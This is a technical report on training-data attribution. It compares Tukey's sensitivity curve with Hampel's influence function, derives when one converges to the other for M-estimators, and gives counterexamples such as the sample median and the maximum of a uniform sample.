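# Sensitivity curves and influence functions in training-data attribution: does the convergence result hold for deep networks?

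## The two measures and their use in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. A developer whose language model gives a wrong answer may want to know which training documents led to it, and a company that pays for its data may want to know whose data mattered. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data curation and compensating rights holders among the uses of attribution. The obvious way to measure a contribution is to train the model twice, once with the example and once without it, and compare the results.

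Hardly anyone measures the effect of each example in a large model's training data by retraining, because it takes one training run per example. Most attribution methods instead use a formula from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can move an estimate. John Tukey's sensitivity curve and Frank Hampel's influence function, two measures from this field, date from around 1970. The sensitivity curve records how much an estimate changes when one observation is added to the sample. The influence function is a derivative that gives the rate at which the estimate changes when an infinitesimal amount of weight is put on one point. For well-behaved estimators, the sensitivity curve approaches the influence function as the sample grows, which is the mathematical justification for using a derivative instead of retraining the model.

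### Hampel's derivative and Tukey's difference

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number or a list of numbers. Hampel's definition treats the estimator as a function $T$ of a probability distribution $F$, rather than of a list of observations. The mean, for instance, maps $F$ to the average value of a draw from $F$. A sample of $n$ observations is represented by its empirical distribution $F_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each observation, so when $T$ is the mean, $T(F_n)$ is the ordinary sample average. Treating data as a distribution allows changes smaller than a whole observation, such as moving a thousandth of the probability onto one value.

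Hampel introduced the influence function in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), the paper that made it widely known, describes its subject as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional", a functional being a function whose input is itself a function or a distribution. Write $\delta_x$ for the distribution that puts all its probability on the single value $x$. Then

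$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The mixture in the numerator is the old distribution with a small share $\varepsilon$ of its probability moved to $x$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the change in the estimate per unit of probability moved. Hampel first called this the "influence curve"; according to *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025), he and others changed the name after the idea was extended to higher dimensions.

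Tukey's measure needs no limit and no population. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, describes it as a variant of the jackknife, an older technique that recomputes a statistic with one observation left out. Tukey added an imaginary observation $x$ instead. If $T_n$ is the estimate from $n$ observations, the sensitivity curve is

$$\mathrm{SC}_n(x) = n\,\big[\,T_n(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, x) - T_{n-1}(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})\,\big].$$

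The sensitivity curve appeared in the mimeographed 1970 draft of Tukey's *Exploratory Data Analysis* but not in the book published in 1977. Huber connects the curve with Tukey's general preference for the batch of data at hand over a hypothetical population behind it.

The sample 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 has a mean of 5. Adding the value 20 makes six numbers and raises the mean to 7.5, so the sensitivity curve at 20 is 6 × (7.5 − 5) = 15. This equals the new value minus the old mean, 20 − 5. The same holds for any added value, so at 1,000 the curve is 995. A single extreme observation can therefore move the mean by any amount, which is why robust statisticians distrust it.

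The influence function of the mean has the same form. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to $x$ changes the mean from $\mu$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x$, a difference of $\varepsilon(x - \mu)$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives $x - \mu$ for any size of $\varepsilon$, so taking the limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$ does not change the result. For most estimators, the result does depend on the size of $\varepsilon$.

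Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, give the general relation between the two measures. When an observation $x$ is added to $n-1$ others, the weight of each old observation falls from $1/(n-1)$ to $1/n$, and the new one receives weight $1/n$. The new empirical distribution is therefore exactly $(1-\tfrac{1}{n})F_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{n}\delta_x$. Substituting this into the definition of the sensitivity curve gives Hampel's fraction with $\varepsilon = 1/n$ and the sample distribution $F_{n-1}$ in place of the population distribution $F$. For the curve to reach the influence function, the step must become small enough for the derivative to describe it, and the sample must come to resemble the population. The expectation that a larger sample will achieve both is a heuristic, and the conditions under which it holds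 need a proof. Nasser (2007), in *Heuristics of Influence Function*, warns that statisticians often treat such heuristics as theorems.

A third measure, the empirical influence function, lies between these two. It is Hampel's derivative taken at the observed sample instead of the population. Machine-learning researchers have a training set and no population, so every influence function they compute is of this kind. The literature does not agree on the name. *Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis* (2007) reserves it for the derivative and uses "sample influence function" for the scaled effect of leaving a point out. *Functional relative error regression under left truncation and right censoring* (2023) gives the name to the sensitivity curve, and *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) lists "infinitesimal jackknife" as a synonym for the derivative. In this report, "empirical influence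 function" always means the derivative.

### Estimators that minimise a loss

Training a neural network turns a data set into a list of numbers, the network's parameters or weights, so a network is also an estimator, though an unusually large one. Understanding Hampel's derivative for such an estimator requires three ideas from optimisation.

The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. For a language model, it is large when the model gave low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For a model with $p$ parameters, the gradient has $p$ entries and the Hessian has $p \times p$.

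An M-estimator is an estimator that minimises an average loss. The sample mean is an example, because it is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i - \theta)^2$. The gradient for one observation is $\theta - x_i$, and these gradients average to zero at the minimum, as they do for any smooth loss. The Hessian is 1.

The influence function of an M-estimator follows from that zero. Suppose $\hat\theta$ minimises the average training loss, and give the example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new minimum lies where the average gradient plus $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of $z$ is zero. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, the average gradient changes from zero to about $H\Delta$, so $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$, and hence

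$$\Delta \approx -\,\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The extra weight moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on $z$, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move in each direction. They move further where the training loss curves gently, because moving there adds little to the loss on the other examples, and barely move where it curves sharply. In the small sample above, the loss on the value 20 has gradient 5 − 20 = −15 and the Hessian is 1, so the rate of movement is 15, as before.

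Hampel's definition takes the weight for $x$ away from the rest of the data, whereas this derivation leaves the rest at full weight. The derivative is the same either way, because multiplying the average loss by $1-\varepsilon$ flattens it without changing where its minimum is.

### The formula in deep learning, and its sign

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this result to deep learning. They took the expression for the parameters from the regression diagnostics of Cook and Weisberg and carried it one step further, to the model's loss on a test example. That test example is the query, and its loss is the measurement, the single number whose change one tracks. By the chain rule, the rate at which the query's loss changes is the query's gradient times the rate at which the parameters move. Everything therefore depends on one product:

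$$S(z, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta),$$

the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient.

A logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s shows why the middle factor, the inverse Hessian, is needed. When Koh and Liang left it out, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With it included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

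Papers differ on the sign of influence. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving $z$ more weight, which is $-S$. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow them in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so a positive value in their review marks a harmful example. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign because their target is removal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, also omit it and write the formula as the estimated reduction in the query's loss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats removing one of $n$ examples as a weight change of $-1/n$ and adding a new one as a change of $+1/n$. Removing $z$ therefore changes the query's loss by about $+S/n$, and adding it changes the loss by about $-S/n$. Here "influence score" will mean $S$, so a positive score marks a helpful example.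 Hampel's influence function, with the query's loss as the estimate, is $-S$.

The same five numbers provide a check, with the value 8 as the query. Its loss at the mean of 5 is ½ × 3² = 4.5, and its gradient is 5 − 8 = −3. The training value 9 has gradient −4, so its score is (−3) × 1 × (−4) = 12. The value 9 is therefore helpful, and the formula predicts that removing it will raise the query's loss by 12/5 = 2.4. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 4, so the loss actually rises by 3.5, from 4.5 to 8. The prediction has the right sign but is well below the actual increase, as expected when one example makes up a fifth of the data.

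That rise of 3.5 is a leave-one-out effect, the change in a trained model's output when one training example is removed and the model is retrained. A sensitivity curve measures the change from adding the example, multiplied by the new sample size. Adding the 9 to the other four numbers lowers the query's loss from 8 to 4.5, so the curve's value is 5 × (4.5 − 8) = −17.5. Dividing this by −5 gives exactly the leave-one-out effect. The only approximation comes from replacing the curve with the derivative.

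The accuracy of the replacement depends on the sample size. Adding 20 as a sixth number has a score of 45, so the influence function of the query's loss is −45. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 0.125, which gives a sensitivity curve of 6 × (−4.375) = −26.25. If the five values are each repeated many times, the mean stays at 5 while the sample grows, and the sensitivity curve at 20 becomes −45 + 112.5/$n$, where $n$ includes the added point. The sensitivity curve therefore converges to the influence function, and attribution relies on this convergence. With a thousand copies of each value, the sensitivity curve is −44.98.

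### The substitution runs both ways

In principle either measure can replace the other, and researchers have made the substitution in both directions. Statisticians compute sensitivity curves when the derivative is hard to find. Alejo, Montes-Rojas and Sosa-Escudero (2021), in *RIF Regression via Sensitivity Curves*, work with a method from labour economics that needs the influence of each person's income on a summary of the income distribution. A formula for this influence exists for the variance and the Gini index of inequality, but not for the general case of a well-known index of polarisation, so they leave out one person at a time and recompute the index. Where they could run both methods, the results were nearly the same. In simulated samples of 500, the estimated effect on the variance averaged 2.999 with the influence function and 3.017 with the sensitivity curve, against a true value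 of 3.003. The recomputation took about two minutes for samples of around 2,000, and they interpolated from a tenth of the data to save time. *γ-ABC* (2020), on a method for fitting simulation models to data that contain outliers, uses the sensitivity curve because the standard definition of the influence function does not apply to its estimator, which uses distances between neighbouring data points.

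Machine-learning researchers instead compute the derivative because retraining takes too much computation. Koh and Liang (2017) call retraining for each removed point "prohibitively slow", and Sindlinger and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible for large language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) still treats the effect of removing data as the gold-standard definition of attribution, and influence functions as a way to estimate it without retraining.

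Derivatives are also useful in economics, even though a single analysis there runs quickly. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) uses them to check whether a few observations decide the conclusions of economics papers. A data set of 400 observations has more than a billion subsets of four, so at one second per analysis, rerunning the analysis without each subset would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager instead differentiate the result with respect to the weight of each observation, then rerun the analysis once without the observations that the derivatives identify. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, they found one household among some 16,500 whose removal flips the sign of the estimated average effect on profit.

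Using the derivative to approximate the finite change is riskier than the reverse, however. A statistician who uses the sensitivity curve has computed a real property of the sample, and the only doubt is how close it is to the limit. Someone who uses the derivative in place of retraining wants the finite change itself, and usually lacks the compute to calculate it and check the approximation. Broderick and colleagues were able to check theirs with one rerun. For a large language model, even one rerun takes a great deal of computation, so most of the confidence in an influence score has to come from the convergence result.

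Koh and Liang state what they assumed: that the parameters minimise the average training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. The training of a deep network offers neither guarantee. Let $\hat\theta(D)$ be the weights that training returns for a data set $D$ of $n-1$ examples, let $z$ be one further example and $q$ a query. The question is then whether

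$$n\,\big[\,L\big(q, \hat\theta(D \cup \{z\})\big) - L\big(q, \hat\theta(D)\big)\,\big] \;\text{ approaches }\; -\nabla_\theta L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

as $n$ grows, when the estimator $\hat\theta$ is a trained network.

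## When the sensitivity curve converges to the influence function

A sensitivity curve is Hampel's fraction evaluated at the sample, with a finite step. Let $F_n$ be the empirical distribution of $n$ observations. When $x$ joins them, the curve is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(x) = \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F_n + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F_n)}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{with}\quad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

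From here on, $n$ is the number of observations before the new one is added. Nagy (2025) defines the curve this way in the course notes *Robust Statistical Methods* and says only that "it can be expected that under reasonable conditions" the curve converges to the influence function.

Adding and subtracting the empirical influence function splits the curve's distance from Hampel's derivative in two:

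$$\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(x) - \mathrm{IF}(x;T,F) = \underbrace{\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(x) - \mathrm{IF}(x;T,F_n)}_{\text{step gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F_n) - \mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)}_{\text{sampling gap}}.$$

The step gap is how far a finite difference is from the derivative at the same sample. The sampling gap is how far that derivative is from the derivative at the population. The lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* cover both gaps in only a few lines and call the argument heuristic.

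Robust statisticians want to describe an estimator independently of any one sample, so they need both gaps to close. For attribution, only the step gap has to close, because retraining and the influence formula both start from the same training set and don't involve the population.

### Smooth functions of an average

The variance shows how much the two gaps differ in size. *Asymptotic expected sensitivity function and its applications to nonparametric correlation estimators* (Zhang, 2024) derives the variance's sensitivity curve for any sample. If the sample has mean 0 and variance 1, the curve at $x = 3$ is $9n/(n+1) - 1$, which is 7.18 for $n = 10$, 7.91 for $n = 100$ and 7.99 for $n = 1{,}000$. The empirical influence function of the variance is the squared distance of $x$ from the sample mean, minus the sample variance, which here is $9 - 1 = 8$. The step gap is therefore exactly $-9/(n+1)$.

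The sampling gap, which attribution avoids, shrinks much more slowly than the step gap. In a sample of 10,000 from a normal population with mean 0 and variance 1, the sample mean typically misses the true mean by about 0.01. That error alone shifts the derivative at $x = 3$ by about 0.06, while the step gap at this sample size is 0.0009.

Zhang's theorem covers estimators that average some quantity $g$ over the data and then apply a function $\varphi$ to the result, so that $T(F) = \varphi\big(\int g\,dF\big)$. It requires that $g$ have a finite mean under $F$, in the sense that $\int |g|\,dF$ is finite, and that $\varphi$ have a continuous and bounded derivative. Then, with probability 1,

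$$\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(x) \;\to\; \Big[g(x) - \int g\,dF\Big]\;\varphi'\Big(\int g\,dF\Big) = \mathrm{IF}(x;T,F).$$

The proof is short. Write $\bar g$ for the average of $g$ over the sample. Adding $x$ moves this average by $s = (g(x) - \bar g)/(n+1)$, so the curve equals

$$\big(g(x) - \bar g\big)\cdot\frac{\varphi(\bar g + s) - \varphi(\bar g)}{s}.$$

By the law of large numbers, $\bar g$ approaches the population average, and $s$ shrinks to zero. The fraction is the average slope of $\varphi$ between two points that are both closing in on the population average. Because $\varphi'$ is continuous, that slope approaches $\varphi'$ at the population average. (If $g(x)$ happens to equal $\bar g$, the estimate does not move and the curve is zero.)

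This argument does not use boundedness. Zhang needs it for a further claim, that the expected value of the curve has the same limit. Zhang presents the variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, as a case of the theorem, but the function $z^2$ has the unbounded derivative $2z$ and so does not meet the stated conditions. The result for the variance is still correct, because the direct calculation gives it without the theorem.

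### Estimators that minimise a loss

The weights of a trained model are rarely an explicit function of a few averages, so attribution needs a result for M-estimators. Nagy and the textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* both derive the influence function of an M-estimator by differentiating its defining equation. This identifies the limit but does not prove that the effect of a finite step converges to it. The proof of convergence compares two minima directly.

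Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the total loss on $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and let $\hat\theta_+$ minimise it after the addition of $z$. At each minimum the gradients sum to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_+) + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_+) = 0.$$

Subtracting the left equation from the right one gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_+) - \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)\big] = -\nabla L(z, \hat\theta_+).$$

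The bracket is the change in a gradient between two points. Such a change equals the Hessian, averaged along the straight segment between the points, times the displacement. Let $H(\theta)$ be the average Hessian of the $n$ old examples at $\theta$, and let

$$\bar H = \int_0^1 H\big(\hat\theta + t(\hat\theta_+ - \hat\theta)\big)\,dt$$

be its average along the segment. The left side is then $n\bar H(\hat\theta_+ - \hat\theta)$. Inverting $\bar H$ and multiplying by the new sample size gives

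$$(n+1)\,(\hat\theta_+ - \hat\theta) = -\,\frac{n+1}{n}\;\bar H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta_+).$$

The left side is the sensitivity curve of the parameters, and the equation is exact. As $n$ grows, the factor $(n+1)/n$ goes to 1. If $\hat\theta_+$ and $\hat\theta$ also converge to each other, the segment between them shrinks to a point, so $\bar H$ approaches $H(\hat\theta)$ and the gradient at $\hat\theta_+$ approaches the gradient at $\hat\theta$. The right side then approaches $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, the empirical influence function, and the step gap goes to zero.

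By the same argument, the loss on a query $q$ changes by its gradient, averaged along the segment, times the displacement. Multiplied by $n+1$, this change approaches $-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is the negative of the influence score.

In the sample 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 from the previous section, where $n$ is small, the error comes entirely from the curvature of the query's loss. Adding 20 moves the mean from 5 to 7.5. This movement of 2.5 is exactly the gradient of the new point's loss at the new mean, 7.5 − 20 = −12.5, divided by $-n = -5$. For the parameter itself, the sensitivity curve and the derivative are both 15, but for the loss on the query 8, the curve was −26.25 and the derivative −45. The gradient of that loss is −3 at the old mean and −0.5 at the new one. Its average between the two is −1.75, and −1.75 × 15 = −26.25. The derivative uses −3 for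 the whole distance, which gives −3 × 15 = −45.

The proof assumes that the two minimisers approach each other, and statisticians have proved this for several classes of estimator. For M-estimators with one parameter, *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions* (Boos and Serfling, 1980) shows that the sample equation has a solution arbitrarily close to the population's once the sample is large enough, provided that the gradient is continuous and bounded and the population's average gradient crosses zero at only one place nearby. Successive estimates that follow this solution converge to the same value, so they also approach each other.

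Christmann and Steinwart give an explicit bound on the sensitivity curve for kernel regression, which fits a flexible curve by minimising a convex loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared size of the curve. If the slope of the loss never exceeds a fixed value, the sensitivity curve never exceeds a constant divided by $\lambda$, wherever the added point lies. With a Gaussian kernel, a loss whose slope is at most 1 and the value $\lambda = 0.05$ from their simulations, the bound is 40. Adding one point to a dataset of 100 can then change any prediction by at most about 0.4. The bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so this guarantee of stability depends on the penalty.

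A penalty of this kind also changes the formula slightly. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to $x$ reduces the weight on the old data but not on the penalty, so the penalty counts for more relative to the old data. Christmann and Steinwart's influence function has an extra term for this effect. The term is the same for every added point, so it does not change the ranking of training examples.

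The proof rests on five conditions:

- The number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows. The exact equation holds for any number, but its right side must stay bounded for the movement to shrink like $1/n$, and a growing list of parameters can break that bound.
- The minimiser barely moves when one point is added. Otherwise the gradient and Hessian at $\hat\theta$ say little about the place where the new minimum lies.
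- The Hessian is invertible and continuous around the minimum. Invertibility allows the division by $\bar H$, and it must not fade as $n$ grows. Continuity makes the averaged Hessian approach the Hessian at $\hat\theta$.
- Training reaches the minimum, where the gradients sum to zero. If training stops earlier, the leftover gradients enter the subtraction. An average gradient of size $1/n$ is already as large as the contribution of one example.
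- The data alone determine the output. If two runs on the same data give different weights, the difference between $\hat\theta_+$ and $\hat\theta$ includes that variation, and the factor $n+1$ magnifies it.

The last condition is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation $T(F_n)$, which writes the estimate as one fixed function of the empirical distribution. *Functional Delta Method* calls this condition "a strong assumption" even for ordinary statistics, which involve no random training.

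### Which kind of derivative is enough

Influence functions exist under very weak conditions, and their existence alone does not make the sensitivity curve converge. The reason lies in how a functional can be differentiable. A derivative at $F$ is a linear map $D$ that predicts how $T$ changes when $F$ moves a small distance $t$ in a direction $h$:

$$\frac{T(F + t h_t) - T(F)}{t} \;\to\; D(h) \quad\text{as } t \to 0.$$

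Gateaux differentiability requires this only when the direction stays fixed, $h_t = h$, so that $F$ moves along a straight line. The influence function requires it only along straight lines towards single points. Hadamard differentiability also requires it when the direction changes, as long as $h_t$ converges to $h$. Fréchet differentiability requires the error of the linear prediction to be small compared with the distance moved, uniformly over all directions. Fréchet differentiability implies Hadamard differentiability, which implies Gateaux differentiability.

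The lecture notes *Statistical Functionals and the Delta Method* give the probability that $X \le Y$, for independent draws from two distributions, as an example of a functional that is Hadamard but not Fréchet differentiable. Let $X$ take the values 0, 0.01, …, 0.99 with equal probability and $Y$ the values 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. Each distribution function lies within 0.01 of the uniform distribution function on $[0, 1]$. If both variables were uniform, the probability would be 0.5. The true probability is 0.5149, while the linear approximation from the derivative at the uniform pair gives 0.51. The error of 0.0049 is about half the distance of 0.01. As the grid gets finer, the ratio of error to distance tends to one half, whereas Fréchet differentiability requires it to tend to zero.

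The sensitivity curve starts from $F_n$, which changes with every new observation, so it doesn't follow one fixed line from $F$. One could take the Gateaux derivative at each sample instead, but that derivative describes what happens as the step shrinks while the sample stays fixed. The curve takes only one step from each sample, of length $1/(n+1)$. Suppose that moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n$-th sample to $x$ changed the estimate by $(n+1)\varepsilon^2$. The derivative would be zero at every sample, but the curve would equal 1 at every $n$, so the gap between them would never close. Convergence requires the linear approximation to stay accurate as the sample changes, as well as when the step shrinks at a fixed sample.

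Several papers state or suggest that Fréchet differentiability is sufficient for convergence. Alejo and colleagues credit this result to a 2006 paper by Nasser and Alam, and Zhang credits a similar one to Boos and Serfling. However, Boos and Serfling's result is about the estimation error $T(F_n) - T(F)$. A Fréchet derivative at the population approximates that error with a remainder smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, which is enough for a central limit theorem. But the sensitivity curve multiplies the change in the estimate by $n+1$, which can make a remainder somewhat smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ grow without limit.

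This happens in a constructed example where the data lie between −1 and 1, the population mean is 0, and the estimate is $m^2 \sin(1/m)$, where $m$ is the sample mean, with the value 0 at $m = 0$. The estimate never exceeds $m^2$ in size, so the functional is Fréchet differentiable at the population and its influence function is zero everywhere. With 9,999 observations and $m = 0.01$, a typical value at that sample size, the sensitivity curve at $x = 1$ is −0.51. With 999,999 observations and $m = 0.001$, it is −0.85. The curve keeps fluctuating however large the sample becomes, because the slope of $m^2 \sin(1/m)$ oscillates ever faster near zero.

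Zhang's theorem excludes this estimator by requiring a continuous $\varphi'$. In general, the derivative must exist at samples near $F$ as well as at $F$, and it must change little between them. This is because, by the mean value theorem, the curve equals the slope of the estimate at some mixture of the old sample and the new one, so it approaches the slope at the old sample if slopes vary continuously and uniformly across samples. In the proof for M-estimators, a continuous Hessian ensures this. Alejo and colleagues make the stronger assumption of two continuous derivatives, and the remainder in their proof then shrinks like $1/n$, as it did for the variance.

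Fréchet differentiability is not necessary for convergence either. The probability that $X \le Y$ is not Fréchet differentiable, but adding one pair of observations changes its estimate by a quadratic function of $\varepsilon$ with bounded coefficients, so its step gap also shrinks like $1/n$. Zhang leaves open the question of a necessary and sufficient condition.

### Using the curve where the derivative is hard to derive

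Where convergence holds, a statistician can compute the sensitivity curve instead of deriving the influence function. The jackknife does this to obtain standard errors, combining the squared changes from leaving out each observation in turn. This works because, as *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* explains, the variance of a well-behaved estimator is approximately the average squared influence divided by $n$, and the scaled changes approximate the influences. Shao, in *Differentiability of Statistical Functionals and Consistency of the Jackknife*, ties the method's success to the smoothness of the functional. The jackknife fails for sample quantiles such as the median, according to *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, unless the number of observations left out at a time grows with the sample size.

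Economists use the curve in regressions on recentred influence functions, a method that Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux introduced in 2009. An ordinary regression estimates how education or union membership changes average pay. To study a statistic such as the variance or the Gini index instead, the method computes each worker's influence on that statistic and adds the statistic itself:

$$\mathrm{RIF}(y) = T(F) + \mathrm{IF}(y;T,F).$$

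These recentred values, which add $T(F)$ to the influence function, average to $T(F)$ because the influence function averages to zero over the population. They can replace pay as the outcome in a regression, whose average slope estimates how $T(F)$ would change if everyone had slightly more of some characteristic. Alejo and colleagues replace the influence function in this sum with the sensitivity curve.

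Alejo and colleagues compared the influence function with the sensitivity curve on the hourly wages of 266,956 American men, surveyed between 1983 and 1985. The coefficient of union membership on the variance of wages, in hundredths, was −15.51 with both methods, and for the Gini index it was −6.62 with both. The sensitivity curve's finite step therefore made no visible difference at this sample size. Interpolating the curve from 1,000 random points changed the coefficients to −16.42 for the variance and −6.89 for the Gini index. Alejo and colleagues consider the interpolation accurate, but it shifted the variance coefficient by more than five standard errors.

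The evidence is weaker for the polarisation index because there is no influence function to compare with the sensitivity curve. In a simulated population with two separate peaks, the true effect on the index was 0.291. A straight-line regression on the sensitivity curve gave an average estimate of 0.441 in samples of 500 and 0.657 in samples of 5,000, so the estimate got worse with more data. A cubic regression gave 0.106 and 0.229, so its estimate improved with more data. This suggests that the error came from the straight-line fit rather than the sensitivity curve, though the two sources of error can't be separated directly without the influence function.

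Zhang's main application is a measure of dependence that Sourav Chatterjee proposed in 2021. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ pairs $(x, y)$ by $x$, replaces each $y$ by its rank, and adds up the sizes of the jumps in rank between neighbours. If these add up to $J$, the measure is

$$\xi_n = 1 - \frac{3J}{(n-1)(n+1)}.$$

$\xi_n$ is near 1 when $y$ depends closely on $x$, because neighbours then tend to have similar ranks and the jumps are small, and it is near 0 when the two are independent. The population version of this measure is a ratio of integrals over conditional probabilities, and its influence function was unknown. Zhang instead takes the expected sensitivity function, which is the average of the curve over all possible samples of size $n$, and lets $n$ grow. For Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the limit matches the known influence functions. For Chatterjee's correlation,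 the limit is bounded, so on average no single observation can move the measure by more than a constant divided by the sample size.

The expected sensitivity curve has a limit even where the curve for an individual sample stays random, and attribution always concerns an individual sample. A new point $(x, y)$ separates two neighbours and creates two new jumps in rank, each of which can be as large as a fixed fraction of $n$. After scaling, their contribution does not vanish as the sample grows. It depends on the $y$ values of the two observations on either side of $x$, which vary from sample to sample unless $x$ determines $y$.

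## Simple estimators for which the convergence fails

The sensitivity curve of the sample median, a much more familiar estimator than Chatterjee's correlation, also stays random. *Limit behavior of the empirical influence function of the median* (Croux, 1998) showed that this curve does not converge to the median's influence function. (Croux calls the sensitivity curve the "empirical influence function".) For a population with median $\theta$ and density $f$, the influence function is $1/(2f(\theta))$ for every $x$ above $\theta$ and $-1/(2f(\theta))$ for every $x$ below it.

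### The median moves by half a gap

Take an odd number of observations, so that the median is the middle one, and add a large value $x$. The number of observations is now even, and the new median lies halfway between the old middle observation and the next one up. The median has moved by half the gap between them, however large $x$ is. If $n$ is even, the median moves from the midpoint of the central gap to its upper end, which is again half a gap. Writing $D_n$ for the gap,

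$$\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(x) = \frac{n+1}{2}\,D_n.$$

The gap shrinks like $1/n$, and the factor $n+1$ cancels the shrinkage. What remains is random. About $n/2$ observations lie above the median, and each of them falls within a distance $s/n$ of it with probability of about $2f(\theta)s/n$. The probability that none does is therefore

$$P(nD_n > s) \approx \Big(1 - \frac{2f(\theta)s}{n}\Big)^{n/2} \to e^{-f(\theta)s}.$$

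So $nD_n$ approaches $W/f(\theta)$, where $W$ is an exponential random variable with mean 1. The same limit appears in statistics notes from the University of Toronto. The sensitivity curve then approaches $W/(2f(\theta))$, whose mean is the influence function.

For a standard normal population, the influence function of the median is 1.25 at every point above the median. However much data there is, the sensitivity curve exceeds twice that value in about 13.5% of samples ($e^{-2} = 0.135$) and falls below a tenth of it in about 9.5%.

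Croux concludes that the median is less robust to single outliers than statisticians commonly believe. The median's reputation rests partly on its influence function, which has a maximum of 1.25 for a normal population, the smallest possible for an estimator of the centre. But adding the value 3 to a large normal sample of $n$ values moves the mean by about $3/n$, and in about 9% of samples it moves the median further than that.

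Attribution uses the derivative at the sample, which is uninformative for the median. If $n$ is odd, moving a share of the probability smaller than $1/(n+1)$ to $x$ does not change the median, so the derivative is zero. The median first moves when the share reaches $1/(n+1)$, which is the step size in the sensitivity curve. If $n$ is even, moving any positive share shifts the median by half the gap between the two middle observations, so the derivative is infinite. The empirical influence function therefore alternates between zero and infinity as the sample grows, and neither the step gap nor the sampling gap closes.

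The random limit also explains why the jackknife fails for the median. According to the Toronto notes, $n$ times the jackknife's estimate of the variance approaches $W^2/(4f(\theta)^2)$, when it should approach $1/(4f(\theta)^2)$. Since $W^2$ has mean 2, the estimate is twice the true variance on average, yet in half of all samples it is less than half the true variance. Bose and Chaudhuri credit Efron (1982) with proving that the estimate is inconsistent. They add that the known fix, leaving out more observations at a time as the sample grows, takes too much computation on large data sets.

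### The maximum of a uniform sample

For the median, the curve at least has the right mean. Zhang gives an example where it does not. Let the population be uniform between 0 and an unknown end point $\theta$, and estimate $\theta$ by the largest observation, $M_n$. Moving some probability to a value $x \le \theta$ leaves the population's upper end at $\theta$, so the influence function is zero, including at $x = \theta$. The sensitivity curve is $(n+1)(x - M_n)$ if $x$ exceeds the old maximum, and zero otherwise. When $x < \theta$, the old maximum eventually exceeds $x$ and the curve converges to zero, as it should. At the end point itself,

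$$P\big(\mathrm{SC}_{n+1}(\theta) > s\big) = P\Big(M_n < \theta - \frac{s}{n+1}\Big) = \Big(1 - \frac{s}{\theta(n+1)}\Big)^n \to e^{-s/\theta}.$$

The limit is an exponential distribution with rate $1/\theta$ and mean $\theta$. Zhang gives the rate as $\theta$, which is correct only when $\theta = 1$. As an independent check, the expected maximum of $n$ uniform observations is $n\theta/(n+1)$, so the mean of the curve is $(n+1)\big(\theta - n\theta/(n+1)\big) = \theta$ at every sample size. With an end point of $\theta = 10$, the curve averages 10 while the influence function is 0.

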